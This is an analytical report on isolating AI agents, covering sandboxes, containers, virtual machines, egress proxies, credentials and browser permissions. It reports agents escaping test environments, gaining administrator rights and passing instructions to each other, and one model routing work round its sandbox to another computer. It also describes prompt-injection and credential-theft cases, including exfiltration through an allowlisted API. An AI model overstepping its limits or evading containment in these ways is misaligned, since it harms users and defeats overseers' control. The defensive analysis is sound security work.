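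Claude Code's sandbox doesn't work on Windows itself, but it does work in WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows. Companies can give Claude's desktop app a list of permitted folders, and on a Mac the sandbox stops shell commands from changing files outside those folders. On Windows, the list doesn't restrict shell commands at all.

### Containers

A *container* gives a process its own file system, list of processes and network connection. It starts with only the files that somebody put into it, so the user's home folder is absent unless the user shares it. An operating-system sandbox usually starts with the user's computer and takes access away. On Linux, containers use many of the same kernel features as bubblewrap and share the host's kernel. Macs and Windows computers usually run Linux containers inside a virtual machine, which adds a stronger outer boundary.

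The main advantage of a container for a coding agent is that it can hold the whole agent. Anthropic says that with Claude Code's built-in sandbox, the file tools, MCP servers and *hooks* (commands the harness runs automatically at set points) still run directly on the host. If the user runs Claude Code in a container, those parts run inside it too. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container configuration for developers who want the agent to work unattended.

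Anthropic also uses containers on its own servers, for code that Claude runs during a chat on claude.ai. Each container lasts for one session and runs under gVisor, a program that handles most kernel requests itself, so the code has little contact with the server's real kernel. The code doesn't run on the user's computer, which keeps the possible damage small, but Claude can't work on the user's files unless the user uploads them.

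The protection depends on what the user shares with the agent. Sharing the whole home folder restores most of the risk. Giving the agent access to the service that manages containers can be even worse, because that service often has broad rights on the host.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, which makes it the strongest of these boundaries. A program called a *hypervisor* runs the virtual machine and controls its access to the real computer, the host. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, it has to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in a feature that connects the virtual machine to the host, such as shared folders or the display.

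The extra separation makes a virtual machine less convenient. The computer has to start a second operating system and give it memory, and the user may have to install programs again inside it. The agent also needs access to the user's work, so most people share at least one folder. The virtual machine can't protect the files in that folder from an agent with permission to change them.

### Claude Code and Cowork compared

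Anthropic chose different boundaries for its two desktop agents because it expected different users. Claude Code's users are mostly developers, who can usually read a shell command and judge whether it is safe. At launch, the agent could read files without asking but needed approval to write files, run commands or use the network. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the prompts, so Anthropic added the operating-system sandbox, which also reduced the number of prompts. Cowork is for office work, and Anthropic didn't think its users should have to judge shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that was always on.

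The first version of Cowork ran entirely in a virtual machine, including the agent loop. The machine could see the folder the user had selected and a folder of Claude's own settings, but nothing else on the host. Passwords stayed in the host's own password store. Unlike in Claude Code, no process outside the machine could grant an exception and run a command on the host. Anthropic later moved several parts out:

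| | Claude Code with its sandbox | Cowork at first | Cowork after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Host | Virtual machine | Host |
| Shell commands and code | Host, under kernel rules | Virtual machine | Virtual machine |
| Built-in file tools | Host, under the harness's rules | Virtual machine | Host, under the app's rules |
| Local MCP servers | Host | Virtual machine | Host |

The agent loop moved to the host because Cowork stopped working altogether if the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude couldn't help fix the problem because it was running inside that machine. With the loop on the host, the file and web tools keep working while the machine is down. Only shell commands and code fail, with a message that the workspace is unavailable.

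Anthropic had other reasons for moving local MCP servers. They were harder to audit inside the machine, and updates to the machine could break the software they depended on. Some also had to work with programs on the host, such as a local database, so they could not have run inside it. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user chooses to install.

Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can access. The code is still restricted in this way, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the agent's own file reading, file writing and web fetching run on the host, where the application relies on permission checks to keep them within the user's settings. A mistake in one of these checks could now expose the user's other files,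 whereas in the original design it would have exposed only what was in the virtual machine. Although a product that often fails to start wouldn't protect many people either, "minimal" seems to slightly understate the effect on security.

Moving MCP servers outside the virtual machine matters more for the email assistant. A user might choose Cowork for its virtual machine and then install a local mail server add-on without realising that the add-on runs outside the virtual machine, with the rights of the user's account.

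Other developers have adopted the same layout. In November 2026, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three sandbox servers for what they call the external sandbox pattern, in which the agent stays outside and sends its code to a sandbox to run. Claude Code and Codex can both use these servers. The layout contains code well, but it doesn't contain tools that the harness runs itself.

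Cowork can share a folder as read-only, with full permission to change it, or with permission to change files but not delete them. The last option would probably have saved Nick Davidov's family photos, though an agent can still overwrite a file that it can't delete. A shared folder can also contain a link to a place outside it, so the software has to work out where the link leads before it checks whether the agent may access that location.

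A virtual machine also hides the agent from the people who are supposed to watch it. Many companies run security software that monitors every program on an employee's computer, but it can't monitor what runs inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring.

In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI reported that an agent in a local Cowork session on a Mac could escape the virtual machine and access sensitive files (OECD, *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files*, 2026). According to 9to5Mac, the next version avoided the problem by running tasks in the cloud by default, but people who still ran Cowork locally remained exposed unless they tightened their settings.

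Many users can no longer run the agent locally. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, tasks in the new combined version of chat and Cowork run only on Anthropic's servers. The agent can still use attached folders, local MCP servers, the user's browser and the screen, but only while the desktop app is open and connected. Closing the app is therefore a simple way to cut the agent off from the computer, though it doesn't cut off access to an online mailbox.

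### When the sandbox blocks real work

Sandboxes often break legitimate programs. A build may need to write to a folder outside the workspace, or a test may need a service that the rules block. In Cowork on Windows, for example, shell commands can't use a USB stick, or a network drive that the user connected after the sandbox started, although Cowork's file tools can. Anthropic tells users to copy the files to a local folder first.

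Claude Code is more flexible. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the model examines the error and may retry the command outside the sandbox. The retry goes through the usual permission rules and needs approval. This saves a lot of trouble when the sandbox is the only cause of the failure.

However, the request comes just after the agent has failed at something the user wanted, when the sandbox appears to be the cause and one click seems to solve the problem. The user may also have no easy way to tell a harmless build that needs one more folder from a command that the sandbox should block, because the agent reports an error and offers the same solution in both cases.

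Users can turn this fallback off in Claude Code, so that every command has to run in the sandbox except for programs they have listed as exceptions. These exceptions are broader than they look, because a listed build program also runs the project's code outside the sandbox. Other products have looser defaults. *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, the documentation for a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, describes a sandbox that is off by default. Even if the user turns it on, the default settings let commands that can't run in the sandbox run on the host.

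Some users eventually turn the sandbox off for everything, as one of the Codex users who lost files had done. Codex originally had no sandbox on Windows. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen recalls that when he joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or switch on Full Access. Neither option was good, but Full Access let the agent finish its work.

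The user can usually make a narrower fix, such as adding a missing folder to the sandbox or, if the build needs many things, putting the whole agent in a container that already has them. Either fix takes longer than approving a command because someone has to find out what the command needed, but the user has to make it only once per project.

An agent can also get round a limit without leaving the sandbox. Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to test a virtual machine product in the cloud version of Claude Code, which can't run virtual machines, so the model ran the tests on GitHub's build service instead. The sandbox had worked as designed, but the model also had access to a second computer. Willison called this a creative solution, though someone who had chosen a sandbox to keep the code off other computers might have been less pleased.

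### Files that other programs act on

An agent has to save its work, so its sandbox normally lets it write to the workspace. Other programs then use the files there, and many of these programs run outside the sandbox with all the user's rights. If one of them treats a file the agent wrote as instructions, it may do something that the sandbox prevents the agent from doing directly.

If a user keeps the agent's shell in a strict sandbox but later runs the agent's program normally, that program has the same access as the user. Code editors make this harder to notice because they automatically use a project's settings to decide how to build or check it, and some settings can start other programs.

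Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, report seven findings of this general kind from their work at Pillar Security. They affected Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent didn't have to break the sandbox. It only had to write something that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe. Cohen and colleagues sort the findings into four classes:

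| Class | Cause | Products | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox rules that allow by default | The rules blocked known dangers but left other features of the operating system available | Antigravity | Google accepted the report as valid but lowered its severity |
| Project settings that act as code | A program outside the sandbox acted on settings that the agent could change | Cursor (three findings), Antigravity (one) | Cursor fixed all three; Google lowered the severity of the other |
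| Commands approved by name | A rule treated a command as safe without considering its options and side effects | Codex | OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a reward |
| Services outside the sandbox | The agent could use a background service with more rights than its own | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |

Project settings are the class with the most findings and also the hardest to eliminate. Programmers have long used these settings to tell their tools how to build and test a project, which was reasonably safe as long as a person wrote or at least reviewed them. An agent can change them during a long task, when nobody is looking. Restricting the agent to writing inside the project doesn't help, because the settings are in the project.

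Sandbox rules that allow actions by default fail for the same reason as command denylists. Approving commands by name has the same weakness as filtering them, but in Codex the approval also let a command affect things outside the sandbox. The agent's process may comply with every rule while a background service does the forbidden work for it.

Google lowered the severity of both Antigravity findings because an attacker would first have to get someone to trust a project containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google didn't patch either one, and argues that trusting such a project is an everyday risk with these agents. That is a good objection for developers, who often open other people's projects. The risk is lower for someone whose agent works only on their own documents.

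Pillar's article describes a product the company sells, which tracks what agents write and which programs then use it. This is a reason to be careful with the article's broadest conclusion, that an agent able to write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". A sandbox with one of these gaps can still stop an agent from deleting the home folder by mistake, which is closer to the harm most users have suffered. The individual findings are better supported, since vendors fixed five of the seven and Google accepted the other two as valid.

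The fixes have to cover programs outside the sandbox as well as the agent. Cohen and colleagues recommend refusing by default, asking the user before an agent creates or changes anything that will run automatically on the host, and limiting access to powerful background services. They also want products to record whether a file came from the user, the project or the agent. Codex's Windows sandbox already protects some sensitive places in the workspace, including the folders where the version-control program Git keeps its data.

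Their most thorough recommendation is to run the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. Developers can already do much of this by using an editor that runs its helpers inside the agent's container, and by testing the finished program there too. It makes sense for an email assistant to save attachments in a folder that no other program opens or processes automatically.

### Project settings that took effect too early

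Sometimes a dangerous file is already in the folder before the agent starts. When a user first opens a folder in Claude Code, the program asks whether they trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that could run before the user answered.

In the simplest case, a developer downloads someone else's project to review a change, and the project's Claude Code settings include a command for the harness to run automatically. Claude Code read these settings at startup, before it displayed the prompt about trusting the folder, so a stranger's command could run on the developer's computer. In the other two flaws, the harness also processed material from the folder before the user had agreed to trust it.

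Sandboxing the agent's shell might not have helped, because the harness itself ran the command as a hook, and hooks run on the host. A better model would not have helped either, because the command ran before the model had done anything.

Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the folder before it reads or runs the project's settings. It advises other developers to be as cautious about opening a project, loading its settings or accepting connections from the same computer as they would be about a request from the internet. The content may come from anyone, even though these steps feel local and therefore safe.

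The fix makes the question of whether to trust a project meaningful, but the user still has to answer it. A developer who wants to review a project has to open it before knowing whether it is trustworthy, and many will probably say yes just to get started. Opening an unfamiliar project in a container or virtual machine is safer because a wrong answer then exposes only what is inside that environment.

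### Whether isolation is enough

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor had all been dependable, while the software it wrote around them had failed. One of its own network controls, for example, let data leave through an approved address. Anthropic attributes the difference to the many years of determined attacks that standard isolation software has survived, and advises developers to use such software where they can and be wary of adding their own parts.

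Several incidents later in 2026 fit this view. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models' hacking abilities and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had given the test environment unintended internet access, so the models hadn't broken out of it. In a more serious incident, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, using computing services from a third company, Modal, along the way. Modal's technology chief said that its isolation had held, and that a customer had left a way to run code there open to anyone on the internet.

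Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes the OpenAI incident in a way that is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's conclusion. Green is a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and describes his post as mostly an attempt to referee other people's arguments. OpenAI's agents had only one permitted connection to the outside, a server that supplied software packages. By late May they had got through it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The server ran a widely used commercial product rather than something OpenAI had built, although the product was not an isolation mechanism.

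People also made mistakes that no sandbox could correct. According to Green, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting messages on the server in late May and did nothing. The company acted in early July, after traffic from the agents crashed the server. Standard isolation is dependable only if someone installs the updates, but the company rebuilt the machine without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, the agents had administrator rights on a research cluster.

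Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thinks a 2025 model with downloadable weights could have done much the same in most networks. Ptacek also thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. If he is right, the incident is evidence of weak sandboxing more than of an unusually powerful model.

There is now evidence against ordinary virtual machines as well. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a post from the security firm Trail of Bits about GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model. Its author had suspected that the model would escape, and was convinced by how often it did and how. The post concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because the machine has too many features to attack, and even a display adds risk. Anthropic's conclusion described its own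 products up to May, and it doesn't show that a hypervisor will contain a model that is good at finding flaws and is trying to escape.

Most agents on home computers don't try to escape, and an operating-system sandbox with sensible rules stops most of the damage that their ordinary mistakes would cause outside the workspace. A container or virtual machine is worth the extra effort when the agent works unattended or handles files from strangers. In either case, it helps to share as few folders and features as possible and to keep the software up to date.

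Green also describes a problem that a stronger boundary around each agent wouldn't solve. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but found they could leave instructions for each other in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the other agents did. Green points out that email, Slack or shared documents could play the same role for personal agents. He compares the result to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The worm would need a message that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the message on. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on such messages, though Green says nobody has yet seen one spreading in the wild.

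An email assistant in a perfectly sealed virtual machine could still help spread a worm, since its job is to read and send messages. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. It gives the example of an agent whose permissions specified which booking service it could call but not whose reservations it could change. Sandboxing controls only what the agent can reach. For the email assistant, requiring the user to approve the exact text of each outgoing message would do more to stop a worm than a stronger virtual machine.

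## Controlling network access and credentials

Most agents need some network access to do their work. A coding agent has to download software packages, and an email assistant has to contact the mail provider. An *egress control* is a rule on which network destinations the agent's code may contact. It can prevent data theft even after other limits have failed, because a thief can't use a copied file until it leaves the computer. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's security testers, calls egress control mandatory for coding agents, along with blocking changes to configuration files and to anything outside the workspace.

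### How an egress proxy decides

The usual way to enforce such a rule is a *proxy*, a program that makes network connections for other programs. The sandbox blocks every other route out, so code inside it has to request each connection through the proxy, giving the site's name. If the name is on an allowlist, the proxy opens the connection and passes data both ways. Otherwise, the proxy refuses or the harness prompts the user. NVIDIA recommends prompting by default, with a narrow allowlist to keep prompts rare and a company-wide denylist that employees can't override.

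Websites encrypt most of their traffic, so the proxy normally sees a site's name but not the page a program requests, the account it uses or the data it sends. Checking only the name is much easier than checking the rest, which requires the proxy to decrypt each request, inspect it and encrypt it again. The programs in the sandbox also have to trust the proxy as if it were the real site, and somebody has to write rules for each service.

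Looking up a site's address can also leak data. Before a program connects to a site, the computer normally gets the site's numerical address from a directory service called DNS. That request can travel to servers outside the computer, and an attacker can hide small amounts of data in it. NVIDIA therefore advises limiting lookups to trusted servers.

The proxy controls only the traffic that goes through it. A mail tool that runs on the host may bypass it by making its own connections. A remote MCP server runs on someone else's computer, so no rule on the user's computer can limit where that server sends the data it receives.

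### Files that left through an approved service

Claude Cowork's allowlist includes Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. Anthropic describes a way to steal files through this connection, reported by someone outside the company. A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account through the API's file-storage function. The proxy allowed the upload because the API was on the allowlist.

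The proxy had applied its rule correctly, but the rule checked only the destination, and the harm came from the function and account Claude used there. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now regards each entry as permission to use every function at that address. Allowing the API so that Cowork could call Claude also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

An agent can also misuse an approved site when no attacker is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which is responsible for the country's cyber security, comments on an ABC News report about an assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. An egress rule would not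 have blocked any of this, since the task required access to the booking site.

Anthropic fixed the Cowork flaw with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to the API. It passes only those that carry the token issued to that machine for the session. It also blocks request options that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. A misled agent can still upload a file, but presumably only to the user's own account. Anthropic put the proxy inside the machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other program.

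This fix has two limits. Code that took control of the virtual machine could probably tamper with a proxy inside it more easily than with one outside, and the token check protects only Anthropic's service. If a user adds a file-sharing site to the allowlist, the agent can use whatever that site offers, with any account whose credentials it has. Each such site would need a similar check. A company could realistically write one for its own API, but most users couldn't write one for every site they allow. It is more practical to keep the list short and consider whether strangers can have accounts on each site.

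A rule that limits network destinations can't control who receives the assistant's email. Once the assistant can send through the user's mail provider, it can send to any address, and the rule can't distinguish a reply to the landlord from a message to a thief because both go through the same provider. The mail tool or the account's permissions have to make that distinction.

### A harmful prompt from a trusted user

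In February 2026 Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher tried to trick an employee. The researcher emailed what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt looked routine, but it included an instruction to read a file of cloud-service credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Over 25 runs of the same prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

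That figure shows that the first theft wasn't a fluke, but it comes from a single well-made prompt and isn't a general success rate for such attacks. The exercise also didn't measure how many employees would have fallen for the email.

As with any pasted prompt, the instruction to send the file was part of the user's own request, so defences that check for departures from the user's intent had none to detect. A *classifier* (a model trained to recognise attacks) might have caught the same instruction on a web page, where it would have conflicted with the user's request. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would also have sent the file.

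A model that refused every request to send credentials to an unfamiliar address would also refuse some legitimate work, because developers sometimes have good reasons to give one service the key to another. Such requests are arguably suspicious whoever makes them, but the model would still have to recognise each harmful one.

Two limits on the agent's environment would have worked without any need to judge intent. A network control could have blocked the connection to the outside address, and a file boundary could have kept the agent out of the credentials folder. It makes sense to have both. Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default but lets commands read most files, so only the network limit is on from the start, and each site the user allows weakens it. A thief may also be able to receive data at an approved address, as the Cowork case showed.

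The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise. When staff shared it on Slack for discussion, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the thread so that staff would notice if an agent had read the prompt.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named this combination. An attacker plants an instruction in something the agent will read, and the agent follows it by collecting the private data and sending it to the attacker. This attack requires all three abilities, so removing any one of them prevents it.

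Willison points out that an agent can send data out through any web request, including one that loads an image, or through a link that it shows the user to click. A single add-on may supply all three abilities. GitHub's official MCP server, for example, could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories and publish pull requests.

By June 2025 Willison had collected dozens of demonstrations of data-theft attacks on commercial products. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which suggests that this was easier than making the model resist malicious instructions. But no vendor can do this for a user who combines tools from several sources, so Willison advises users to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

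He is also deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. Models have since become much harder to fool. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate rose to around 5% to 6%. That is still too high for an email assistant, because a stranger can easily send it a hundred messages.

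An email assistant has all three abilities by nature. A mailbox is private, strangers write much of what is in it, and its main purpose is to communicate. Removing any one of them has a cost:

| Ability removed | How to remove it | What the user loses | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | A separate mailbox that receives only selected messages | Answers that draw on old correspondence | Theft of the selected messages |
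| Untrusted content | The assistant sees mail only from known senders | Help with new contacts | A known sender forwards hostile text or loses control of their account |
| A way out | The assistant writes drafts but can't send them, open pages or load images | Automatic replies | The user sends a draft without reading it |

For most people, the least disruptive restriction is to stop the agent from sending data out on its own. Reading each reply before it goes out, as in the email table earlier, adds little more than a click per message. On Gmail, the mail tool itself has to block unapproved sending, because the usual permission to write drafts also allows sending. The user also has to remove any other tool that can send data, such as a shell with network access, and avoid clicking unfamiliar links in the assistant's answers.

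An assistant that replies automatically can leak stolen data even if it writes only to the person who sent the message, because that person may be the attacker. A better compromise is to limit what the assistant can read while it writes the reply. If it can see only the conversation it is answering, it can reveal little that the other person hasn't already seen. But it then couldn't check the calendar before accepting the landlord's visit, so the user would have to handle that reply or supply the date.

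The trifecta describes only theft, but agents can cause other kinds of harm. Yue's agent cleared out her inbox without sending anything, and an assistant that can draft but not send email might still have permission to delete it.

### Where to keep credentials

A stolen credential can do more lasting damage than a stolen file, because the thief can keep using it until it expires or somebody cancels it. Developers often store keys in project files or in environment variables, settings that a program normally passes to any program it starts. An agent's code may therefore receive keys its task doesn't need. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, two specialists at the US standards agency say it has also become common for people to give agents their own passwords. A service may then be unable to tell the agent from the user.

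One remedy is to keep secrets outside the sandbox, as Cowork does by leaving them in the host's password store. NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task needs. Ideally, a separate program called a *broker* keeps the permanent secrets out of the agent's reach and supplies temporary tokens on demand. An agent can't leak a secret it never receives, but it may still be able to misuse the access that secret provides. For example, a mail tool that holds the password will send a harmful message for the agent just as it would a useful one. Hardy's compiler had the same problem, because the user who named the billing file didn't need permission to write to it.

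Short-lived, narrow tokens reduce what a thief gains. An ordinary API key works for anyone who has a copy, and usually gives broad access to a service. A token can instead permit a few operations at one service and expire when the job ends. NIST also recommends tying each token to a secret key, which a program must prove it holds whenever it uses the token. A thief who copies the token then can't use it without also copying the key. NIST also describes a newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets programs ask for more detailed permissions. A mail provider could use it to let an agent read and draft messages but not send or delete them, though the provider would have to build that option.

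An expiry date on a token does little to protect against an agent that follows a planted instruction while the token is still valid, because the agent can forward a password-reset message in seconds.

Another approach is to give the agent its own identity, so that a service treats it as a separate party acting for the user. The agent can then have fewer permissions than the user, the service's records can show which of them acted, and the user can revoke the agent's access without changing their own password. Cowork does part of this by giving each session's virtual machine a token with reduced rights, separate from the user's sign-in. Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have a full identity or inherit the user's permissions, and thinks the answer may be a mixture. A separate identity doesn't limit the agent by itself, because an agent with full access to a mailbox can do as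 much harm there under its own identity as it could with the owner's password.

These measures would have had different effects in Anthropic's two cases. Keeping the cloud credentials out of the agent's reach would have stopped the pasted prompt from stealing them. It would not have protected the Cowork user, because the attacker supplied a key and wanted the files. The session's token prevented that theft only once a proxy required it on every request. If the stolen cloud credentials had been short-lived, the thief would have had less time to use them. A separate identity for the agent would mainly have helped investigators afterwards.

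A user can undo much of this protection by typing a password into the conversation. MCP allows requests for more information during a task, and NIST warns that these could include requests for the user's credentials. MCP's specification warns developers not to use the feature for sensitive information. Whatever the user types may become part of the prompt and end up in a log, so it is safer to enter passwords only on the service's own sign-in page.

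### Official guidance

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It advises developers to make each agent a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. It also recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and checking permissions at every request. If software checks only at startup, an attacker can use a permission that should no longer apply. The guidance's examples of excessive access include an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

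The agencies also list outbound network access among the actions that may need a person's approval because mistakes can do serious harm. Requiring approval for every connection would be hard, and NIST warns that people who face too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. A more workable reading of the advice is to put routine destinations on an allowlist and require approval for new ones.

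The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and the Australian Signals Directorate gave individuals the same advice after the gym incident. Taken literally, this advice rules out an assistant for an ordinary mailbox, which holds bank statements and password resets. An assistant with a separate mailbox for a sports club's fixtures would probably fit the advice.

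NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to show how existing standards can apply to agents, including OAuth, which lets a user give a mail tool access to an account without sharing the password. They ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

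In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, Booth (2026) set out design principles in a post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the identity project, is still taking comments on it, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The centre now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) The US government has no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies, the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

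Home users will probably wait longer than companies for standard ways to identify agents. Booth and colleagues limit the first phase of their work to businesses, which have more control over their agents and the systems those agents use, and may cover individuals' agents later. By contrast, an online shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. NIST notes that FIDO, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is exploring credentials that would identify an agent and tie it to its user, but this work is also at an early stage. For now, a home user can get some of the same benefits by giving the assistant its own mailbox and running its code under a separate account on the computer.

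## Limiting the browser and the screen

A network rule can block a website, but it can't detect whether the user asked for a page or what the agent does once the page is open. Both matter to someone who wants an assistant to open web pages only on request, and both depend on how the agent operates the browser and whose logins the browser holds.

### Page structure and screenshots

An agent has to turn a web page into something a model can read. The harness can send the page's structure (its underlying text with the links, buttons and form fields marked) and let the model pick an element, or it can send a screenshot and let the model pick a point to click. Some agents do both.

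The structure can include text that the page never displays, so an agent may read instructions that a person looking at the page would not see. It can also include text that the page deliberately masks. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) compared seven browsers with built-in agents and found that some could read a password the user had typed, even though the page displayed it as dots. A screenshot is closer to what the user sees, but the model then has to guess what a button does from its appearance.

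With either method, the harness has very little information about what an action does. A mail tool has separate operations for archiving and deleting, so a rule can allow one without the other. On a webmail page, both are clicks. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rule allowing clicks at one position on the screen would be nonsensical, because the same position can hold a different button on another page or in a smaller window.

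Some websites now offer agents named operations through a proposed standard called WebMCP. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes how ChatGPT can use these operations in place of some clicks and typing. This would make rules about an agent's actions much easier to write, but only for sites that provide the operations.

### The user's rights on every open account

When someone logs in to a site, the site stores a small piece of data called a *cookie* in the browser. The browser sends it back with every later request, and the site treats those requests as that person's. An agent working in the same browser can therefore act as that person without a password. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide to letting Codex operate a desktop, tells users to review the agent's website actions as if they were their own, since sites may attribute its clicks and form submissions to the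 user's account.

Browsers keep websites apart with the *same-origin policy*, which stops a page from one site reading pages or cookies from another. A shop's page in one tab can't read the bank's page in the next. But the policy applies to web pages, and an agent may be able to read both. In tests in January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner used instructions hidden on one site (a prompt injection) to make the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, hand over content from another. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the conditions for the same theft if an injection succeeded. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access and were safer, but their agents could do less.

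So in the more powerful browsers, the separation between sites was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. However, the demonstration used test pages, and the theft works only if the sensitive site lets other sites display it inside their own pages and has fairly loose cookie settings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end injection attack.

The simplest protection is a browser, or a separate browser profile, with no logins. A misled agent can then do only what any visitor to a site could do, although it can still leak whatever the user has told it. If a task needs an account, the user can log in to just that one. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, is hopeful about a more refined version, in which the user picks which sites the agent may use and the browser enforces the choice. Browser makers could build this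 because browsers already separate sites.

### What counts as asking

Suppose the user types, "Look up the boiler firm's opening hours on its website." The firm's page links to a separate booking company. The firm has also changed its name, so its old address redirects to a new one. The user's bank is open in another tab, and an email from the landlord mentions a page of repair terms. The user might limit the assistant to the firm's site, or might limit it to reading pages without submitting anything. The two rules often disagree:

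| What the agent does next | Only the firm's site | Only reading |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the firm's contact page | Allowed | Allowed |
| Follows a link to the booking company | Refused | Allowed |
| Follows the redirect to the firm's new address | Refused | Allowed |
| Reads the bank page in the other tab | Refused | Allowed |
| Opens the page named in the landlord's email | Refused | Allowed |
| Cancels the repair visit on the firm's site | Allowed | Refused |

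The rule on sites keeps the agent out of the bank but lets it cancel the visit, while the rule on actions prevents the cancellation but lets the agent into the bank. Most people would want both rules, plus an exception for the redirect. Even reading can leak data, because an agent can put private information into the address it opens. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) reports that Chrome therefore restricts model-written addresses to known, public ones.

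Links and redirects can take an agent past a harness that checks only the addresses the agent requests. In early tests by Meng and colleagues, an agent that could not go directly to a forbidden site still reached it through other pages. The harness has to check every address the browser is about to open, whatever started the navigation. Chrome is meant to work this way, with a model that checks each new site for relevance whether the agent chose it or a page redirected the browser there.

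A "background tab" can be one the agent opened while the user was on another site, or one the user opened for some other purpose. 9to5Google (2026) reported at the launch of Chrome's agent that it works in a new, specially marked tab while the user visits other sites, so it may open pages the user isn't watching. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* states that the agent also works across the user's open tabs. Someone who asked it to use one page probably didn't mean to give it access to the others.

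The page in the landlord's email is the hardest case, because whether the agent may open it depends on what the user asked. "Check the terms the landlord mentions" is a request to open that page, but "Has the landlord replied?" is not. The email alone doesn't count as permission, since anyone can send one. Software can't reliably tell these two requests apart without a model's help. As a cruder safeguard, it can ask the user before the agent opens any site for the first time, whoever named it.

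### Site permissions in late 2026

The main products differ in whose logins the agent can use and in who approves a new site by default.

| Product | Logins available | Who approves a new site by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | The user's own | Claude's automatic check in the newer side panel |
| Gemini in Chrome | The user's own | A model in Chrome, plus the user for sensitive sites |
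| ChatGPT cloud browser | Only those made in that browser | The user |
| ChatGPT built-in browser | Only those made in that browser | The user |
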